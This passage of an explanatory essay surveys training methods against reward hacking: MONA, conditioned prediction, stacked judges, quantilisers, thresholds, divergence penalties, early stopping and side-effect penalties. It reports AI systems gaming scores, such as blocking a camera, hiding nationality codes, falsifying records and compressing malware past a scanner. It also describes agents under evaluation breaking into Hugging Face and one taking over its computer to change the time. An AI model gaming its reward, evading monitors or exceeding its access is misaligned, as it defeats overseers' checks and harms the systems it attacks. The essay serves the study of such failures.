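| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

"Ideal" means that the approval came from the exact value of each move to a program that already did the task as intended, so the overseer knew the right answer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues also tried weaker overseers by adding random errors to the approval. The program being trained then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors they found a horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera. With no approval and a horizon of one step, it couldn't solve the task.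 When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the horizon could be longer before cheating appeared, but a designer can't rely on that without knowing how many steps the easiest way to cheat would take.

MONA also worked when training started from a program that always blocked the camera. The program learned the intended behaviour instead, because training no longer rewarded blocking the camera. MONA's success therefore did not depend on the program never having found the broad strategy.

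### Approval that depends on results

All of this depends on keeping results out of the approval. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that training didn't change, let the copy make the decision, and used that decision's score as the approval. The model soon began to encode nationality in its summaries again, because a favourable tone influenced the copy too. Its own optimisation was as short-sighted as before, but the approval now included the distant result, as expected from the rewriting of V into step scores.

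Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank approval methods by how much each relies on results. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the job. This limits the program to plans the overseer could carry out. They expect that it will often be better for the overseer to estimate how useful the action would be if the program continued, without watching it do so. More powerful forecasting brings back more of the danger. Traders in a prediction market on loan decisions might notice the code in a summary and forecast a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good. At the other end of the ranking, an overseer who runs the whole task and approves whatever scored well has recreated ordinary training.

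Realistic overseers will be trained models with flaws, and Heath made a first attempt at testing such an overseer on the camera task. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the difference between the estimates served as the approval. In the best run, the program never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. A program that can barely push a box has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The result does show that approval can be too poor to teach the task, at least in so short a run.

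### What MONA costs

Judging every step takes far more work than checking one result. If the parcel program gives 1,000 commands a day, the dispatcher has to make 1,000 judgements instead of looking at one entry. The firm can train a model on a sample of the dispatcher's ratings, but that model can also be wrong.

The method also gives up good strategies that nobody can recognise in advance. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. However, MONA need not be limited to human performance. Assuming that training finds the best possible answer, they prove that if the approval measures how well an expert could continue after each action, the trained system does at least as well as the expert.

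In January 2025 they judged MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, since developers could still detect and correct cheating before it did catastrophic harm. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it less certain that developers can do this, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let the evaluation continue. It is unclear whether MONA would have prevented the break-in, because the attack happened during a test, and a training method can influence a test only through the habits it has already built. Step-by-step approval might have withheld the earlier reward from the agent that took over its computer to change the time, provided the overseer recognised what the command was for.

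Removing the reward for long schemes also does not ensure that a system has none. A model may pick up aims from pretraining or generalise from its training in an unexpected way, then choose a step that commits its later self to those aims. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that a harmful plan could happen to consist of steps that each look best to a person at the time. They do not guarantee against either outcome, and claim only that training will not push towards it.

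### Prediction with a condition attached

In Nordby's preferred approach, a developer trains a model only to predict, with no reward for results, then adds a condition that describes the kind of output wanted. The courier firm could collect logs of many working days, have reviewers label each one "honest" or "dishonest", and train a model to predict the log from the label. The firm would then enter "honest" and let its software carry out the predicted commands.

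*Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* argues that such a predictor has little of the instrumentality that distant rewards encourage. Faulty labels also affect a predictor differently from a program trained on rewards. Suppose the reviewers labelled 1,000 logs "honest" but missed ten false entries among them. A perfect predictor would write a false entry on 1 per cent of days, and more training would only bring an imperfect one closer to that rate. If the firm instead rewarded a program for whatever the reviewers passed, and false entries succeeded more often than honest attempts, the share of false entries would keep growing.

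The choice of condition matters, though, because asking a predictor for an extraordinary result selects as strongly as keeping the best of a great many attempts. Suppose the firm asks for an "honest" log in which the parcel arrives within one minute. No real delivery is that fast, so the only logs that meet the condition are those with a false entry that was overlooked, and the model will produce one every time.

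A good predictor can also become part of a system that does more than predict. The commenter who imagined ten clever people talking at a thousand times normal speed then gave this simulated committee an internet connection and the means to improve its own AI. That system makes plans and carries them out, even though each part only predicts what the people would say next. The author agreed in reply that low instrumentality is necessary for this path to safety but not sufficient, though it at least gives people a better chance of working out what the model's internal numbers mean. The author was not very optimistic about preventing some company from removing the safeguards three weeks later. Another commenter suggested adding protection outside the model by monitoring large-scale computing and making it harder for an AI to copy itself across the internet.

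### Judges as part of the reward

A general objection to process supervision, MONA and learned monitors is that each adds a judge, whose verdict becomes part of the reward once training uses it. The program then maximises "delivered: yes" plus whatever the dispatcher, the reward model and the monitor will accept. If that combination still differs from what the firm wants, strong enough optimisation will exploit the difference.

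Extra judges make it harder to find a trick that fools them all. Suppose each of three judges misses one trick in ten, independently of the others. Only one trick in 1,000 then gets past all three. But if training tries 100,000 different tricks, about 100 will get through, and training will reinforce those. If the judges are copies of one model, they tend to miss the same tricks, and as many as 10,000 could get through.

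Farquhar and colleagues describe the same danger for monitors. Suppose a program meant to earn money starts emailing malicious software, and a scanner catches it. If ordinary training penalises the program whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the program may learn to compress the software so that the scanner can't read it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Under MONA, compressing the file would bring no extra reward unless it also looked more useful to the overseer.

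One answer is to train the judge alongside the program and have it keep a record of every trick caught so far, so that each new version of the program has to find a new one. This helps, but the program can get more feedback than the judge. It can get a score for every attempt its developer's computers can run, while the judge has to learn what people would object to, and a person has to decide the borderline cases however many computers the developer runs.

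MONA only partly answers the objection. The program still gains by making its present action look good, but training does not reward it for preparing the judge over many steps, for example by slowly winning the dispatcher's trust. A commenter on the researchers' blog post asked whether a computer-using agent trained this way would learn only to please its judges and achieve nothing. One reply was that if the agent were booking a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu but would then approve going back, so the agent would be slow rather than useless. Another was that it is clearly easier to fool a person about the result of a task that took weeks than about a single step. This is plausible for clicks on a website, but less so for a line of code whose effect even an expert would struggle to predict.

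The objection is about very strong optimisation, but present systems can fail long before that point. The agents that attacked Hugging Face plainly described their actions as out of scope, but the scorer never took those descriptions into account. Even a mediocre judge of individual steps might have caught many of those actions. But what a judge reads can also sway it, as the transcripts of the attack swayed GPT-5.6 Sol.

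A developer can also ask the program to report any cheating after each episode and give it a separate reward for an accurate report. Training must not apply that reward to the actions in the episode, or the program could learn to cheat to have something to report. Honest reports would give the judges examples of the tricks they miss. They would not help with tricks that the program has learned to leave out of its reports, and the number of such tricks again depends on how hard training searches. With three independent judges and 1,000 tricks to try instead of 100,000, only about one would get past them.

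## Limiting optimisation pressure and side effects

A developer who lacks good enough judges can keep the sparse score and either search less hard for ways to raise it or penalise the program for what it changes along the way. The parcel program would still get its point for "delivered: yes". Most of these methods need an example of acceptable behaviour to start from, and the protection they give depends heavily on that example.

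### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser in a 2016 workshop paper. The courier firm would start with a trusted distribution, such as the plans its human dispatchers might make for a parcel, each with the probability that a dispatcher would choose it. The program would rank these plans by expected score, keep the best-scoring fraction q of the probability, and pick a plan from that fraction at random. At q = 1, it imitates the dispatchers. As q approaches 0, it acts more like a maximiser limited to plans a dispatcher might make.

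Keeping a fraction q makes each surviving plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. If Q(a) is the chance that the quantiliser picks plan a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm that plan a does and the score overlooks, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the dispatchers' plans. If their plans do £1 of unscored damage on average, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does at most £100 on average. Nobody has to identify the harmful plans in advance. Taylor also showed that quantilisation is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

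Suppose a dispatcher would falsify the record once in a million parcels. At q = 0.01, the program would falsify it at most once in 10,000, however high a false entry scores. By contrast, keeping the best of ten million attempts made a broad strategy almost certain. The firm could approximate the quantiliser by drawing 1,000 plans, keeping the best ten and choosing one at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

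The loss in score can be small. If honest plans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.99, as in the earlier sampling example, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 averages about 0.985, compared with an average of 0.989 for the best of 1,000 honest plans.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned its score for leaning forward. In another, a pinball program could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Carey approximated quantilisers by training networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations.

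In all three environments, the quantilisers did better at the intended task than programs trained to maximise the score. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the theorem, so meeting those conditions did not predict where the method would help.

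### When the guarantee gives little protection

Harmful plans have to be rare in the trusted distribution. If dispatchers falsify one record in 50 and false entries score highest, the best one per cent of plans consists entirely of false entries. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would then falsify every record. The bound on the probability of harm still holds, but it is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

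Unscored benefits can also hide harm. Suppose one dispatcher plan in 100 includes warning the caretaker about a broken lift, which does 99 points of good that the firm doesn't score. Each of the other 99 plans does 1 point of unscored harm. The good and harm average to zero, so the dispatchers look harmless. If the warnings take time and lower the score, the quantiliser discards the plans that include them and does 1 point of harm every time. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to cases where such benefits have an upper limit. If they have no limit, only imitating the dispatchers keeps a guarantee.

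Repeated choices can undo the protection too. Suppose a fraud takes five commands, and a dispatcher in the same position would give each of them one time in ten, so the complete fraud has a probability of one in 100,000. If the program chooses each command separately with q = 0.01, every step can become certain, because commands that lead to the fraud may fill the best one per cent each time. Quantilising over complete plans with the same q keeps the fraud's probability at no more than one in 1,000. Even then, the risk adds up over many parcels. If one parcel in 10,000 gets a false entry, a firm that sends 10,000 parcels a day should expect about one false entry a day.

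Weak optimisation without a trusted distribution provides no such limit. Turner and Tadepalli's results on power-seeking cover quantilisers whose base distribution treats all outcomes equally. In their Pac-Man example, such a quantiliser survives two times in three on average for any q, just as a maximiser does. The example shows that a program can optimise more weakly and still favour outcomes that keep its options open, though it doesn't treat survival as bad.

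### Scores that stop at "good enough"

The firm could instead set a threshold and give full marks to any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. An honest plan with a 97 per cent chance would then score the same as a false entry that is sure to work, so the choice between them would depend on how the program searches. A program that tries routes before database commands will probably stop at an honest plan, but one that tries database commands first may stop at the false entry.

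Choosing at random among acceptable plans makes the result easier to predict. Suppose half of the dispatchers' plans are honest and meet the threshold, and one in a million is a fraud that also meets it. The chance of picking a fraud is then about two in a million. If the firm raises the threshold until only one plan in ten million is honest and meets it, while the frauds still do, about ten in eleven of the acceptable plans are frauds. A threshold set too high therefore selects for broad strategies as strongly as maximising does.

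*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that visits every state at least once, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold and stays there. If few states show falsely high rewards, the agent loses little true reward on average. Because the agent visits every state, including dangerous ones, this method is acceptable only where a first visit does no lasting damage.

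A commenter on *When to use quantilization* applies thresholds to teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If teachers are paid for reaching a set score instead of for every point, good teachers who care about real learning can reach it without teaching to the test, but weak teachers still have a reason to teach to it. A threshold for the parcel program would likewise remove the gain from cheating on easy deliveries, but not on impossible ones.

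MIRI describes another objection to agents that settle for "good enough". Such an agent might build a maximiser to do its work, because that would be an effective way to pass almost any threshold. A quantiliser is less likely to do this if such plans are very rare in its trusted distribution.

### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers of language models commonly use a divergence penalty, which lowers the score as the new policy departs from a reference policy. Training maximises

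E[reward] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the reference policy and β the price of departure. The divergence, in units called nats, is the average of log(π/π₀) over what the new policy does. It is high when the new policy often does something that the reference policy almost never does.

For a single choice, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each plan by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose honest plans all score 0.99, and a false entry scores 1 and has a reference probability of one in a million. With β = 0.1, the false entry's probability barely changes. With β = 0.001 it rises to about 2 per cent, and with β = 0.0005 to 99.8 per cent. Halving β when it is already low can therefore make an occasional fraud the normal behaviour.

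A score without a maximum makes it harder to choose a useful penalty weight β. In the example of counting a day's recorded chess wins, perfect play scored ten and writing to the results file scored a million. If the file edit has a reference probability of one in a million, β must be above about 72,000 to keep the edit less likely than perfect play. With β that large, the difference between six honest wins and ten would hardly affect the policy.

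Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that no penalty on divergence from the reference policy is large enough to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the score if those errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above a million then have a probability of one in 10¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 increases its average reward by at least 10, but diverges from the reference by only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance fell as e^(−t) instead, increasing the average reward by 10 would require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

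The new policy behaves almost exactly like the old one 99,999 times in 100,000, so it may be no more useful even though its average reward is much higher. On most tasks this only wastes training, but the rare exception becomes the main concern when a system could do catastrophic harm in one attempt.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two openly available reward models, which are networks trained to score text as people would. For one of these models, making one per cent of outputs the best text their search found would use about 13 nats and add less than 0.03 to the reward. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. A maximum score also prevents the problem, but can create another. A share-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid losses beyond the cap.

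Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for thresholds. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the threshold eventually selects outputs that are no better than average, because they passed through extreme error. Light tails don't guarantee success either, because errors may be more common in bad outputs. Kwa and colleagues think this may explain why earlier work found that optimising a reward model too hard made language models worse.

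### Imitations that leave room for simple plans

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a weakness in the reference policy. Developers usually can't use trusted people as the reference, so they use a model that predicts what those people would do. Suppose a dispatcher would never delete customer records, but the predictor is uncertain and gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. A program that deletes records one time in 1,000 then has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the dispatcher.

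A careful predictor has to leave room for this in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. One explanation might describe how dispatchers have always worked. Another might be identical except that, after the first snowfall at the depot, the dispatchers do whatever gives the highest score. If it has never snowed there, both fit the data equally well. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe, the second explanation gets at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one-millionth, of the first one's weight.

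The program can wait for snow and follow the exceptional explanation from then on, which takes at most 20 bits in total, or about 14 nats. More data about ordinary days doesn't help. Some simple events will no longer be unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows extremely slowly.

No computer can run the ideal predictor, so the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model released in December 2023. The model played both a teacher and a student in conversation. The researchers trained the teacher to elicit replies with positive sentiment from the student, and limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

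An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say almost nothing, so that the student also fell silent. It used much of the limit in the first few turns, after which silence was the predictable continuation and used few nats. With a limit of 10 nats, it succeeded only part of the time. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat version about 89 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat version about 85 per cent of the time.

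Silence is a narrow strategy, and the teacher couldn't act outside the conversation, so the experiment provides little evidence about frauds or break-ins. It does show how a system can incur a one-time penalty to enter a simple pattern and then stay there. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations. A developer who watches only the average divergence per word could miss it, because that average falls as the conversation grows.

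As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns it. If a dispatcher would never delete records under one such explanation, deletion gets a probability of zero. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks a person for help. Under the theory's assumptions, staying close to this reference also means staying close to the trusted people. Nobody knew how to build a practical version when they proposed it, so they could not test it.

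### Counting the situations a policy reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the usual penalty, which compares the actions two policies choose, with one that compares how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. Typing a single password into the wrong system barely changes a day's actions, but it may take the parcel program into a part of the firm's network that dispatchers never visit and keep it there all day.

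They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)² under the old policy. If a situation goes from one in a million of those the program reaches to one in 100, this adds about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence but about 100 to the chi-squared divergence. The heavy-tailed example, which had a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, would have a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

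Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the score and the true goal are correlated in the situations the reference policy reaches. They prove that a strong enough penalty for diverging from that policy puts a lower limit on how much the true result improves, and that a better correlation allows a weaker penalty. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training. In all four settings, penalising divergence in the situations reached gave better true results than penalising divergence in actions. The method needs an extra network to estimate the divergence, and a reference policy that usually reaches acceptable situations.

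### Stopping before the true result gets worse

A developer can also leave the score unchanged and stop training early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to work out when to stop. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's return rises as its point moves in that direction.

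We can picture the solid as a flat field where the score rises fastest to the east and true reward rises fastest 60 degrees north of east. Each step east gains 1 unit of score and 0.5 units of true reward. Training moves east until it reaches a fence at the edge of the field, then follows the fence south-east. Each step along the fence still raises the score, but only by 0.71 units, and it lowers true reward by 0.26 units.

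Their stopping rule relies on this slowing down. If the designer knows that the angle between the score and the true goal is at most θ, training should stop when the gain in score per unit of distance falls below sin θ, with the score's direction scaled to length 1. For 60 degrees the limit is 0.87, so training stops at the fence. But if the true goal had been 60 degrees south of east instead, following the fence would have gained 0.97 units of the true goal per step, and stopping there would have missed that gain.

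Karwowski and colleagues tried many small environments, including grids, decision trees and random networks of states. The true result rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. Their rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer's value for θ is too small, its guarantee no longer holds. They also found that the falls were less severe in short-sighted agents, which agrees with the reasoning behind MONA.

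In a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers' forum post explaining the paper, John Wentworth objected that a score usually fails because it stops resembling the true goal at all in new conditions. For example, a reward for dead snakes worked until people began farming snakes. One of the researchers agreed that two rewards can look alike in familiar behaviour but be far apart by the paper's measure, which gives unfamiliar states and actions as much weight as familiar ones. The designer then has to estimate how much the rewards differ in situations nobody has yet encountered.

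Another commenter suspected that the rule would stop a Super Mario player before it cleared the first pit, because early progress to the right is also consistent with the goal of falling in. The reply was that a bound on the angle rules out goals so opposed to the score. The commenter who had proved the power-seeking theorems, evidently Turner, doubted that training a language model resembles movement through this solid. Like MONA, early stopping puts no limit on how long an agent searches during a test.

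### Charging for side effects

Side-effect penalties, which avoid the need to list forbidden actions, require a measure of how much the program has changed the world. Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed one such measure, called relative reachability. It compares how easily each possible state of the world can be reached from the current state and from a baseline state, then averages the reductions. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so it incurs a larger penalty than moving the vase.

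Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2019, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. In simplified form, an action a in state s earns

R(s, a) − (λ / n) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Q_i measures how well the agent could pursue one of n other goals after the action, and λ scales the penalty for changing these values. Gains count as well as losses, so acquiring the password to every van would incur a large penalty even if the program never used it.

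In one of their gridworlds, a box blocked the agent's shortest route to its target. Taking that route pushed the box into a corner, where the agent could never move it again. With the penalty, the agent took a longer route that left the box movable. The other goals were random, so the designers hadn't told the agent that boxes mattered. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later used a single random goal in SafeLife, a larger game with changing patterns of cells. The agent completed its tasks with fewer side effects and a modest loss of performance.

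Choosing the baseline is harder than these examples suggest. If the penalty measures change from the world's starting state, it also counts changes that other people make, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, this led an agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it. Measuring change from what would have happened if the agent had never acted creates a different problem. An agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the rescue and the penalty counted its survival as a change.

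Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems in those tests. But if the program has already sent a van towards a wall, doing nothing leads to a crash, so braking counts as a change to the world. The program should have been penalised for the danger when it set the van moving, which requires a model that predicts the crash.

A side-effect penalty can also make a small fraud more attractive. Delivering a parcel uses fuel, a driver's time and space on the road, while falsely recording a delivery changes one entry that anyone can change back. If the penalty is 0.05 for an average delivery and 0.001 for the edit, the score for honest work falls from 0.99 to 0.94, while the score for the false entry falls only from 1 to 0.999. The fraud's advantage grows from 0.01 to about 0.06. The penalty may still deter the program from coercing a clerk or taking over the firm's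 computers, if it counts those effects.

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) considers how to measure the total difference an AI makes, for instance by comparing many facts about the world if it is switched on with the same facts if it isn't. A useful AI has to make some difference, so they look for ways to allow only the intended one. In one example, a laser can destroy an approaching asteroid but needs two coordinates. Two AIs each calculate one coordinate, assuming that the other's answer won't arrive. Each coordinate has little effect by itself, but people can use both to aim the laser. The designers still have to make sure that the AIs don't coordinate in some other way.

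### What each method requires

| Method | What the designer must supply | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | A trusted distribution of complete plans, and q | Plans that no trusted person would make |
| Threshold | A level that honest work can usually reach | Improvement above that level |
| Penalty on actions | A reference policy and a price | Successful behaviour far from the reference |
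| Penalty on situations reached | The same, plus an estimate of how often each policy reaches them | Useful situations that the reference rarely reaches |
| Early stopping | A limit on how far the score departs from the true goal | 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, on average, in small environments |
| Side-effect penalty | A baseline, a measure of change and a price | Useful work that changes a lot |

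Only the penalty on actions has been widely used in language models, but in 2025 Qiying Yu and colleagues left it out of DAPO, a training method for models that reason at length, because they expected such models to move far from their starting point. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty has also worked in language-model training. The experiments described here with quantilisers, early stopping and side-effect penalties used games and small simulated worlds. None involved a language-model agent running commands for hours, so they provide little direct evidence about the agents of 2025 and 2026.

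The July incident suggests how hard it would be to supply a good reference policy. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, about 700 of them, or 3.5 per cent, attacked Hugging Face. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that used the behaviour of all 20,000 as its trusted distribution could choose the attack every time. A policy that always attacked would diverge from that reference by as little as 3.4 nats, well within the smaller allowance in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. The developer would first need a reference policy that reports failure when a task is impossible.
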